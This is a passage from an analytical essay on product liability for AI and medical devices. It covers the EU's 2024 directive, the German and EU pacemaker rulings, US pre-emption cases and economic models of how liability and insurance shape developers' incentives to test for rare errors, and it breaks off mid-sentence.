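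Other plaintiffs have followed Garcia. The National Law Review describes a consolidated action against OpenAI whose plaintiffs accuse the company of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and giving it a "sycophantic design". Google still opposes this approach. In May 2026 it asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability claims (Mealey's, 2026, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*).

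Google's argument matters more for random errors than the dispute over tangible goods does. Garcia's claim could proceed because it concerned the design of the app. If a patient complains only that one letter contained a wrong dose, the complaint is about an output, which a court could easily regard as information rather than a product. A complaint that the software lacked a dose check would be safer because it concerns design. The distinction between design and output, which allowed Garcia's claim to proceed, therefore makes it harder to treat a single wrong output as a manufacturing defect.

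### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, which ends the debate in Europe over whether software is one. According to the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the law, this covers AI systems, whether installed or used over the internet, and their developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

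Member states have to bring national laws implementing the directive into force by December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that day on. The original text covered only products launched after December 9, which left those launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, until a correction in May 2026. A model already on sale stays under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update, or substantial change through continuous learning, makes it a new product.

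Many countries were late in putting the directive into national law. With less than four months until the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only three that had finished. Twelve more had draft laws, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. On December 4, Januschewsky could find only a ministry's draft in Austria, with no government bill before parliament.

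The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a European in Ashley MacIsaac's position could not use it to claim for a cancelled concert. It also excludes property that people use only for their work.

Information is not a product, which may block some claims over wrong AI outputs. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A wrong dose in an AI-written discharge letter looks similar, but the patient could argue that the software made the mistake while running, and the EU says it covers software because running it can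 cause damage. Courts have not yet decided whether such a mistake is only bad information or a defect in the software.

### Safety that people can expect

Under European law, which does not use the American categories, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, and expectations are especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. A claimant does not have to present an alternative design, and the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

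A court must consider several factors that concern learning systems, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after the product goes on sale and the moment the product left the manufacturer's control. For most AI systems that moment comes late, because the developer can still update them. The EU adds in the recitals that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It also says that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that the system may err cannot make a defective product safe.

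These provisions prevent a developer from using unpredictability as an excuse, but they do not specify how many wrong doses the public must accept. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. This may include documents the developer has to compile from its existing records. For a random error, the most valuable document would often be a table of the system's known failures. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

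A court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The EU's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes during normal use, so a court would presume a defect in a case like Gladys Escola's. A letter that prescribes 500 milligrams instead of 50 also looks like an obvious malfunction, but a cancer-detection program that overlooks one tumour does not, because even a good program misses some.

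If the defect is proved and typically causes that kind of damage, the court presumes causation too. Another presumption applies in technically complex cases if the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving the case even after disclosure and can show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. Someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and in March 2026 business leaders meeting in Brussels warned that uneven national laws would increase litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

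The presumptions are most useful when the facts are hidden. For the discharge letter, both sides may agree on the error rate and on how the model produced the wrong digit, and still disagree about whether one wrong dose in 10,000 letters is a defect. A presumption of defect would shift the burden of proof to the developer, but the judge would still have to decide how safe such a model must be. The presumptions also don't help a patient who sues the hospital for negligence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have eased such claims, and lawmakers disagreed in October 2026 about reviving AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

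### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can still escape liability through the development-risk defence. It must prove that no one could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product was sold or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance of the defect.

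A German case about another exploding bottle suggests that this defence should not cover a random error merely because nobody could have known that the particular letter would be wrong. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a reusable mineral water bottle that had burst and injured a child. The producer argued that no available test could have found the flaw in that bottle. The court rejected the defence because everyone in the industry knew that such bottles sometimes crack. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model writes wrong doses cannot rely on being unable to predict which letters will contain them.

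The defence is more plausible for a kind of failure that no known test would have revealed. An error that would have shown up only after 300,000 trials was still discoverable, and it does not appear to matter that few developers would have paid to run them. Because a developer can usually still update its model after release, it has to keep up with better testing methods for as long as it has that control.

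Member states can restrict or exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary will limit it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A patient harmed by an AI defect that no one could have discovered might therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

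## Risk of failure as a defect: pacemakers, heart valves and medical AI

Implanted medical devices posed the problem of random errors long before AI did. A manufacturer may know that a few in every thousand of its pacemakers will stop working early, but have no test to identify which ones. Removing a suspect pacemaker requires surgery, so courts have had to decide whether a risk of failure is itself a defect, even in a device that may be working perfectly.

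### The pacemakers nobody examined

In July 2005 the American manufacturer Guidant told doctors in a letter that a seal in some of its pacemakers could decay and let the battery run down without warning. *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), quotes the letter. Guidant had sold 78,000 of the devices, and about 28,000 were still in patients. It expected between 0.17% and 0.51% of those to fail, and in January 2006 it raised the estimate to between 0.31% and 0.88%. Doctors could sometimes identify a device that already had the fault, but no test could predict which others would develop it.

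On the higher estimate, replacing every pacemaker would have taken between 114 and 323 operations for each failure prevented. At about €6,000 an operation, roughly what a German appeals court allowed in a related case, preventing one failure would have cost between €0.7 million and €1.9 million. Guidant instead advised doctors to consider replacement for patients who depended on their pacemaker, and offered free devices. Although nobody could predict which pacemakers would fail, doctors could identify the patients whom a failure would harm most, so an operation can be worthwhile for some patients and not for others even if all their devices are equally likely to fail.

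Two German patients had their pacemakers replaced that autumn. Nobody examined the old devices, which no longer exist, so nobody can know whether either had the fault. The patients' health insurer sued the importer, a German company that was by then part of Boston Scientific. The insurer claimed a share of the cost of the original implants, in proportion to how much of the devices' working life had been lost.

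The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a pacemaker could be defective merely because others like it were unusually likely to fail. In March 2015 the EU court ruled that it could. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) explain in *Can a normally functioning medical device be a defective product?* that if products such as pacemakers have a potential defect, a court may treat the whole group or production series as defective without proof that the individual device is. The EU judges relied on the patients' vulnerability and the "abnormal potential for damage". They also held that an operation to replace a defective device counts as personal injury, so the manufacturer must pay for it if it is necessary to overcome the defect.

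The German judges applied this ruling in June 2015 and found for the insurer. An expert had put the risk of failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level for pacemakers. The defendant argued that nobody could have foreseen the fault, but the expert had said that the seals fell short of 1999 standards and that better ones were possible then. The judges did not need to decide whether the fault lay in design or manufacturing. The same approach would help a patient harmed by an AI-written letter, because it would avoid the argument over whether the product is the model or the individual letter.

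### How high the risk has to be

The BGH ruled the same day, in a judgment with the same title, on a Guidant defibrillator, an implant that gives the heart a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. A magnetic switch could stick and prevent the shock. Guidant had confirmed four such faults in 46,000 devices, and no patient had suffered anything worse than having the device replaced. The court still treated every device in the series as defective.

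In *Produkthaftung* (2023), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld the dismissal of a claim by a woman whose artificial hip had a ceramic liner that broke within four years. One expert's figures suggested that 0.82% of the manufacturer's liners of that size broke, compared with 0.2% for liners of all sizes made from the same material. The appeals court had found the data unreliable and the difference too small in any case. It added that doctors would not replace a working hip because of a 0.82% risk, whereas mere suspicion of a fault can justify replacing a pacemaker.

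| Device | Failure rate | Compared with similar devices | Did the courts treat the whole group as defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidant pacemakers | 0.31% to 0.88% (forecast) | 17 to 20 times as high | Yes |
| Guidant defibrillator | About 0.009% (confirmed) | No figure given | Yes |
| Ceramic hip liner | 0.82% (estimated) | About 4 times as high | No |

The hip liner's estimated failure rate was more than 90 times the defibrillator's, so no single threshold can explain these results. The severity of a failure matters, and so does whether a sensible doctor would act on the suspicion alone. Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015) notes that neither court said how high the risk must be, or whether a single failure would be enough. By the same reasoning, AI software that decides when to deliver a shock would need to be far more reliable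 than software that looks for sprained ankles. The EU's 2024 directive keeps the rule on production series in its recitals.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objects in *Don't skip a beat* that the manufacturer's own advice may determine what it has to pay. Guidant had told doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers, so it had to cover the operations. For the defibrillator, it had recommended only that doctors reprogram the device to switch off the magnet function. The German judges sent that case back for the lower court to decide whether reprogramming was enough. A manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to recommend the cheaper remedy, and a surgeon who operates anyway may be blamed for an unnecessary operation.

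The ruling also makes it risky for a manufacturer to investigate its own products, because what it finds can be used against it, as Guidant's own letter was important evidence against Guidant. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, notes that manufacturers have no incentive to monitor their products more than regulators require unless what they learn reduces their liability.

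### The short circuit that Guidant kept quiet

Guidant had been less open about another defibrillator, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR. In 2002 it learned that the device could short-circuit while trying to deliver a shock. It changed the design that year but kept selling older units without telling doctors about the fault. In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died when his defibrillator failed. The New York Times reported the fault that May, after Oukrop's doctors had pressed Guidant to disclose it. By then Guidant knew of 26 failures among about 26,000 older units, or about one in a thousand.

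Guidant defended its silence by arguing that replacement surgery was riskier than leaving the devices in place. That may have been true for the average patient, but the fault was much more dangerous for someone likely to need a shock. Oukrop's doctors knew how ill he was, but to decide whether he should have an operation, they also needed to know how often the device failed, which Guidant knew and had not disclosed. Even together, those facts would not have shown whether his particular unit was faulty.

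Boston Scientific, which bought Guidant in 2006, agreed to pay up to $240 million to settle about 8,500 patients' claims over Guidant's heart devices. The claims far outnumbered the known failures. In a criminal case in 2011, a federal judge also ordered Guidant to pay $296 million for failing to report safety information properly to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Because this penalty was for concealment, it gave manufacturers a reason to disclose failures as well as prevent them.

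### Heart valves that had not broken

The Björk–Shiley convexo-concave heart valve contained a disc held in place by small metal struts. If a strut broke, the disc could escape, and about two-thirds of the patients whose valves failed this way died. Surgeons implanted some 86,000 of the valves between 1979 and 1986. Several hundred broke, but most patients had a working valve that might last the rest of their lives.

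American courts were reluctant to compensate these patients for living with the risk. In *Khan v. Shiley* (1990), a California appeals court held that a woman whose valve still worked had no product liability claim, although she could sue for fraud. In Europe, the Boston Scientific ruling might have let her treat the valve as defective and, if she needed it replaced, recover the cost of the operation.

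A class action did more for such patients. In 1992 a federal court in Ohio approved a settlement with Pfizer, which owned the valve's maker. Pfizer agreed to pay between $80 million and $130 million for patients' medical and psychological consultations. It put another $75 million into research on how to identify valves likely to break and into replacement surgery for high-risk patients. Patients whose valves broke later could claim fixed compensation, generally between $500,000 and $2 million.

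This settlement is unusual because its research fund paid for work on predicting which valves would fail. Researchers found that larger valves and valves in younger patients were more likely to break. They also tested whether X-ray images and sound recordings could detect a strut that had already cracked at one end. Better detection could also save Pfizer money, since it would not have to pay compensation for fractures that doctors prevented. But a replacement operation could itself kill the patient, so doctors had to weigh that risk against the estimated risk of a fracture.

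### When a regulator has already accepted the risk

In the United States, FDA approval can prevent patients from suing. In 1996 a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of 8 and advised against using it in arteries like Riegel's. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, arguing among other things that the design and label were defective.

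The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) had received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding form of review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. A federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. A majority of the US Supreme Court held that negligence and strict liability claims impose such requirements, so the law blocked, or "pre-empted", the Riegels' claims.

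Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the FDA weighs a device's risks against its benefits, while a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design". The FDA had once approved a heart pump for children, even though fewer than half of those using it survived, because the children had few alternatives. If the FDA gave premarket approval to an AI cancer detector knowing that it missed one tumour in twenty, a patient whose tumour was missed could not argue that a safe design would miss only one in forty.

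Patients can still bring parallel claims, which accuse the manufacturer of breaking the federal rules. For example, the patient could sue if the developer had sold a different version from the one the FDA approved. Courts disagree about whether patients can sue a manufacturer for failing to report malfunctions to the FDA, the kind of claim that would fit Guidant's conduct.

Scalia's argument is weaker for rare failures, because the regulator may not know how often they occur. By the rule of three, about 34,500 devices would have to work without a fault to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was no higher than that of the defibrillator's sticking switch. Few trials of implants are nearly that large. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, quoted a former FDA chief counsel's warning that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify potential problems. In such cases,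 pre-emption protects the manufacturer from claims over a risk the FDA never considered.

Most AI-enabled devices do not have this protection. The FDA cleared more than 95% of those on its list through the 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this review focuses on equivalence rather than safety and does not block ordinary negligence and strict liability claims. The 510(k) route is also much more common for devices in general, with 3,148 clearances in 2005 compared with 32 premarket approvals.

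A developer can still tell a jury that the FDA cleared its product, but *FDA Regulatory Compliance Reconsidered* (Tobias, 2008) found that comparatively few states gave great weight to FDA compliance. A developer that measured its error rate well enough to obtain premarket approval would have much stronger protection from lawsuits. In principle, this gives developers a reason to make their error rates predictable, though the cheaper and faster 510(k) route is probably more attractive to most of them.

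### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability can also affect companies that only supply materials. In the 1980s a firm called Vitek made jaw implants, each containing about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients and their spouses then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers also left the market.

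Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain the decision with a simple model. A supplier with no production costs sells 1 − p units to implant makers at a price of p, and expects to lose l on each unit because of lawsuits. Its profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

which is highest at a price of (1 + l)/2. Without lawsuits, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells 0.5 units. If l is 0.2, it charges 0.6 and sells 0.4. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover the expected loss, so the supplier leaves the market. Galasso and Luo count legal costs as part of l, along with the supplier's dislike of risks whose probability it cannot estimate. A supplier may therefore leave even if it expects to win in court.

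To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, since breast implants had led to similar lawsuits and patients might have lost confidence in both products. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, each narrow category of implant technology had about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 otherwise expected, a drop of 36%. Implant patenting by US firms also fell significantly relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Patenting of new polymers did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

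Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract any benefit of having fewer faulty implants. Earlier research, including their own, had found that liability on average encourages innovation, partly because firms develop safer products. Their second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), found that lawsuits led both the firms sued and others selling the same type of device to launch fewer new devices. Launches of other types of device did not fall, and neither did patenting.

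Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers could withdraw from AI in a similar way. The letter-writing model discussed earlier caused $2 of expected harm per letter. Suppose a start-up had built it on a large company's general language model and paid that company five cents a letter. If courts made the large company bear even a tenth of the harm, it would lose an average of 15 cents per letter, and might forbid medical uses rather than negotiate a higher price with each start-up.

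Congress tried to bring back the suppliers of implant materials with a 1998 law that protected them from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implant. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. A similar exemption for AI would be harder to justify because the developer of a language model can often do more than the start-up to reduce the model's errors, whereas DuPont had little influence over how its polymer behaved in a patient's jaw.

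### Recalls and injury reports for medical AI

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The researchers linked these early recalls to a lack of clinical testing, which the 510(k) route often does not require.

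A recall usually happens because someone has found a recurring fault that the manufacturer can correct. If a program misses one tumour for no apparent reason, there may be nothing specific to recall, so these figures provide little information about random errors.

The American system for collecting reports of malfunctions and injuries, which might otherwise fill the gap, was not designed for AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues studied the reports on devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all concerned a handful of products, and the researchers concluded that the system was insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective. Doctors notice when a defibrillator fails to deliver a shock, but a tumour that a program misses may be found years later, and even then perhaps nobody will connect it with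 the program.

The reports also don't include how many times a device was used. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 after. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the reports do not show that AI caused the problems, and nobody can calculate whether the failure rate rose without knowing how many operations used the system before and after 2021.

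A patient relying on the Boston Scientific ruling would face a serious obstacle, because most kinds of medical AI have no known normal failure rate. Pacemakers had one, so the expert in that case could say that the risk was 17 to 20 times the normal level. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect a decline when patients or equipment change.

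### One version in every hospital

A developer can often send a software correction to every hospital within days, whereas replacing 28,000 pacemakers would have taken 28,000 operations. The closest precedent for such a correction is the defibrillator that doctors could reprogram. If an update fully restores the safety that patients are entitled to expect, a European court would have little reason to make the developer pay for replacing the system. Leaving a known fault uncorrected is also much harder to defend when correcting it requires no surgery.

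But an update cannot help patients whom the old version has already harmed. Suppose a flawed program has read 100,000 scans and missed 200 tumours that a sound version would have found. If a radiologist can review a scan for $50, reviewing them all would cost $5 million, or $25,000 per missed tumour, far less than it would have cost to prevent a pacemaker failure. The EU court's reasoning on replacement surgery gives some support to making the developer pay for the review, but a court might not accept that a second look at a scan counts as personal injury, since it is not an operation.

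Updates can also introduce new faults in many devices at once. Guidant's pacemakers failed one at a time, and none had failed before its 44th month, so the company had a chance to warn patients after the first few cases. In 2024 a new version of a phone app for controlling Tandem's insulin pumps kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pumps' batteries. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries by mid-April. Tandem issued a corrected version, but the faulty one had already reached patients across the country.

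The crashes made that fault visible, but an update that made a cancer detector slightly worse would produce no alarm, and every hospital using it would miss more tumours from the first day. Releasing the update to a few hospitals first and comparing their results with the old version's would limit the damage, although a small trial would still miss a very rare error. The developer needs to keep the old version. Nobody could examine the two German pacemakers after the hospitals had removed them, but an expert can run an archived model thousands of times on the same scan and measure how often it is wrong.

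## Incentives: does liability reward finding out when a system fails?

An expert can measure how often an archived model fails, but someone has to pay for the thousands of runs. A developer could also pay for such tests before anyone is hurt, to find the patients, equipment or requests on which its system fails. Whether it does depends partly on how much it would legally have to pay if it didn't find out about these failures.

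### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer is about to release a program that looks for tumours on chest X-rays. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the program does badly on images from one old type of scanner. This weakness would cause $10 million of harm. Having a radiologist double-check the images from those scanners would cost $3 million and prevent $8 million of the harm. A test would show whether the weakness exists.

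Without the test, the developer does not pay for the double-checks, because they cost $3 million and would prevent only $1.6 million of harm on average. The expected harm is then $2 million. With the test, the developer pays for the double-checks only if it finds the weakness, which happens one time in five. In that case the total cost is $5 million, made up of $3 million for the double-checks and $2 million of harm that the radiologist cannot prevent. The average cost with the test is therefore $1 million, half the cost without it, so the test is worth up to $1 million to society.

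A strictly liable developer bears all these costs, so it will also pay up to $1 million. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that this holds generally, while the result under negligence depends on how much knowledge the court expects of the developer.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | Expected cost with it, before paying for the test | Most it would pay for the test |
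|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Negligence, judged as if it had known of the weakness | $2 million | $600,000 | $1.4 million |
| Negligence, judged on what it actually knew | $0 | $600,000 | Nothing |
| Negligence, judged as if it had run every test worth its price | $2 million if the test costs under $1 million, otherwise $0 | $600,000 | $1 million |

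If the court judges the developer as if it had known, testing is worth more to the developer than to society. Once it has tested and hired the radiologist, it is no longer negligent, and patients bear the remaining $2 million of harm. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) reached the same result for firms seeking advice about their liability, which buy the right amount under strict liability and too much under negligence. Under either rule, firms buy too much advice about the mistakes that courts are likely to make.

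The excess arises only if a negligent developer must pay for all $10 million of harm. In *Causation and Forseeability*, Ben-Shahar (1997) explains that the law should, and ordinarily does, limit liability to the harm that proper care would have prevented. Here that harm is $8 million, and limiting liability to that amount brings the most the developer would pay for the test back down to $1 million.

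A court that considers only what the developer actually knew has the opposite effect. A developer that has a 20% suspicion and hasn't tested its system has no duty to hire the radiologist and owes nothing, so it would turn down even a free test. If its suspicion were 40%, the radiologist's double-checks would be worth their cost even without a test. The developer would be negligent unless it paid $3 million for them, so it would gladly test in the hope of avoiding the expense. This rule therefore discourages testing most when suspicions are weak, as they usually are with rare errors.

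The last rule in the table comes closest to the legal phrase "knew or should have known". Ben-Shahar calls the idea "expensive foreseeability", meaning that the law should excuse only risks that would have cost too much to anticipate. The rule gives the right incentive but is hard for a court to apply, because the court has to work out what the test would have cost and how likely the weakness seemed beforehand. It is also hard for the patient, who usually has to prove that the developer should have run the test. When patients can't prove that, the rule works like the one that considers only actual knowledge.

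Uncertainty about the standard of care may strengthen the incentive to find out when a system fails. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, note that when a firm cannot be sure how much care a court will demand, negligence starts to resemble strict liability, because even a careful firm expects to pay sometimes. AI developers probably face this uncertainty now, since no court has settled how much testing they owe the public.

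Shavell's result for strict liability assumes that the developer cares only about average costs, can pay what it owes, and faces a claim for all the harm it causes. The last assumption fits AI badly, since a patient may never learn that a program missed a tumour. When some victims don't sue successfully, the developer's incentive to find out about a risk can shrink much faster than its liability. If only half the victims in the X-ray example did so, the most a strictly liable developer would pay for the test would fall from $1 million to $200,000.

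### Insurance against bad news

Insurance can remove even the incentive to test that strict liability provides. Suppose the X-ray developer can buy full cover at a premium equal to the expected harm. If it does not test, it pays a $2 million premium and faces no further cost. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying $5 million, made up of $3 million for the radiologist and a $2 million premium. Testing saves $1 million on average, but a cautious firm may still prefer the certain $2 million.

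Economists use the term "classification risk" for the danger of turning out to be a bad risk. Crocker and Doherty (2000), in *Why people buy liability insurance under the rule of simple negligence*, use it to explain why people insure against negligence when, in theory, they could avoid liability by taking due care. People may have to learn how dangerous they are before they know what due care requires, and some would rather insure than find out, even if the information is free.

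Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, extended the analysis to strict liability and four versions of negligence. Without insurance, even cautious firms gain from learning about their risks under strict liability. With it, they gain only if

ΔA > R

where ΔA is the average saving from better-chosen precautions and R is the most the firm would pay to avoid the classification risk. In the X-ray example ΔA is $1 million. The developer would refuse a free test only if it would pay more than $2 million to escape a one-in-five chance of losing $5 million.

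A start-up whose only product is the X-ray program might well feel that way. A large company with many products probably would not, and its shareholders can spread their money over other firms. The theory fits individuals better, and insurance pays nearly everything for some of them. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American companies had to pay out of their own pockets.

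The theory also assumes that insurance costs no more than the expected harm. *Efficient Liability Law with Costly Insurance* puts the usual loading, the extra charge for the insurer's own costs and profit, at 30% to 40%, which makes staying ignorant and insured less attractive. The theory further assumes that the insurer can tell whether the developer has tested. In earlier work on how often accidents happen, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information always had a positive value to firms if insurers could not tell.

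A better policy could remove the problem. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's design, applied to the X-ray program, every developer would pay $1 million for insurance. A developer that tested its program, found the weakness and hired the radiologist would get a $3 million rebate, so testing would leave a developer with a total cost of $1 million whatever the result. The insurer would break even, because for one developer in five it would pay the $3 million rebate and $2 million for the remaining harm. Developers would have to buy the policy before they tested, because one that already knew its program was sound would not pay $1 million for it.

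### Harms nobody had imagined

A developer can't decide to test for a harm it has never thought of. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2024), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, argue that negligence has an advantage over strict liability here because its judgments reveal more about new dangers. They consider people who do not know that a product could exist, that an injury is possible, or that a familiar product can cause a familiar injury. A lawsuit under either rule makes the new danger public. Under strict liability the court only has to award damages, but under negligence it also has to say how much care was required, and other firms can work out from this how likely the harm is.

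For example, suppose an unexpected failure of hospital software would cause $50 million of harm. Reducing its probability, p, by a share s costs $1 million × s². The best s makes the following sum as small as possible:

$1 million × s² + p × $50 million × (1 − s)

The solution is s = 25p, where s is the share by which a careful developer would cut the risk. If a court rules that this share is a quarter, every other developer can infer that p is about 1%. Under strict liability, each would have to do its own research to learn p.

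The argument holds only if the court knows p and sets the standard correctly. Chakravarty and colleagues also assume that firms know the cost of precautions, can pay any damages and care only about averages, and they acknowledge that real standards of care may be less precise than theirs. AI cases have so far supplied little information of this kind. MacIsaac dropped his claim against Google, and Cruise settled with the woman its car dragged. A jury that finds a developer negligent need not say how much testing would have been enough. Publishing reports of new kinds of failure would spread much of the same knowledge without waiting for a judgment.

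In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1997), Ben-Shahar observes that courts often judge a product's design using information that scientists lacked when the manufacturer sold it, as in asbestos litigation. Under this approach, the X-ray developer would face the second rule in the table instead of the third, and would have a strong reason to test before release. But if no test could have revealed the danger, judging by hindsight cannot encourage testing and, like strict liability, can only raise the product's price or keep it off the market. The European development-risk defence excuses the manufacturer in that case.

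### The two dosing assistants under three rules

Information about risk is valuable only if it can change what someone does before an accident. A more exact measurement of System A's error rate would usually change nothing, because A makes 10 errors per million uses and checking every use makes sense only above 40. Without System B's flags, a $20 check on a random use of B would prevent only $15 of expected harm, so nobody would check, and B's errors would cost $15 million a year. With the flags, errors and checks together cost $1.7 million a year, so the flags are worth $13.3 million a year.

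Whether anyone will pay for them depends on the liability rule. Suppose users check a recommendation only if they would otherwise be liable.

| Who is liable | Developer and users' cost with A | Developer and users' cost with B | Which system they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users only, for negligence | $0 | $200,000, paid by users | A |
| Developer strictly, with no duty on users | $5 million, paid by the developer | $15 million, paid by the developer | A |
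| Developer strictly, except where the user ignored a flag | $5 million, paid by the developer | $1.5 million for the developer and $200,000 for users | B |

Hospitals prefer A under the first rule, as the Hand formula implied. Strict liability for the developer does not correct this on its own. The pharmacists have no reason to look at B's flags, so all 30 errors reach patients, and the developer would do better to sell A. The developer would gain from making errors rarer but not from making them predictable.

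Under the third rule, a hospital that ignores a flag pays for the resulting harm, so hospitals check the flags. B's developer then pays for three errors a year instead of 30, and B costs the developer $3.5 million less than A. The developer can cut its price by $200,000 to cover the hospitals' checks and still come out $3.3 million ahead. Liability therefore rewards developers for making errors predictable only when someone has to act on the warnings.

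The law could also achieve this by making hospitals strictly liable for every wrong dose. They would then bear $5 million a year with A and $1.7 million with B, so they would pay up to $3.3 million a year more for B. Errors would therefore lower the price the developer could charge, but only if hospitals knew both systems' error rates.

A contract might also get hospitals to check flagged uses. A strictly liable developer could pay them $20 for each flagged use they checked, spending $200,000 to avoid $13.5 million of damages. It could also design B to withhold a flagged dose until a pharmacist approved it. Strict liability without a duty on users would then favour B after all. But it is hard to make sure that the pharmacist really checks, because the software can record a click but not whether anyone compared the dose with the patient's chart. A pharmacist who would be held responsible for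 a careless approval has more reason to make that comparison.

One weakness of the third rule is that the developer will want to flag as many uses as it can if every flag shifts liability to the user. If it flagged all million, it would owe nothing, and the hospitals would have to spend $20 million on checks or ignore the flags and pay for the harm. A court could limit the defence to flags that a reasonable user would act on, but it would be too lenient if it judged this by the average across all flagged uses. B's 27 flagged errors represent $13.5 million of expected harm, so checking would look worthwhile on average even if the developer spread them among 675,000 flagged uses. Hospitals may be better placed than courts to prevent excessive flagging, since they can count a system's flags within days and refuse to buy one that raises too many.

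### When a record of failures becomes evidence

All this assumes that a developer that gives users a list of where its system fails will pay only for future errors. In practice, people the system has already harmed may use that list as evidence, much as the German insurer used Guidant's letter to doctors.

In 1982 the Supreme Court of New Jersey suggested in an asbestos case that liability for dangers discovered after sale would lead manufacturers to "invest more actively in safety research". Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that for products already on the market it can reduce that investment. Past customers, lawyers and juries take a recall as an admission that the product is dangerous, so it attracts claims that nobody would otherwise have brought, including some for injuries with a different cause.

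In Ben-Shahar's model, V is the value of continuing to sell the product, q is the chance that it is harmful, and H is the harm of the relevant kind that future customers would suffer if it is. The product itself causes a share s of that harm, and other things cause the rest. Society gains from a recall if

V < q·s·H

The manufacturer also thinks about past customers, whose number relative to future ones is a. If it keeps selling, it pays only for the share s. If it recalls the product, every past customer with that kind of injury sues and wins. It therefore recalls only if

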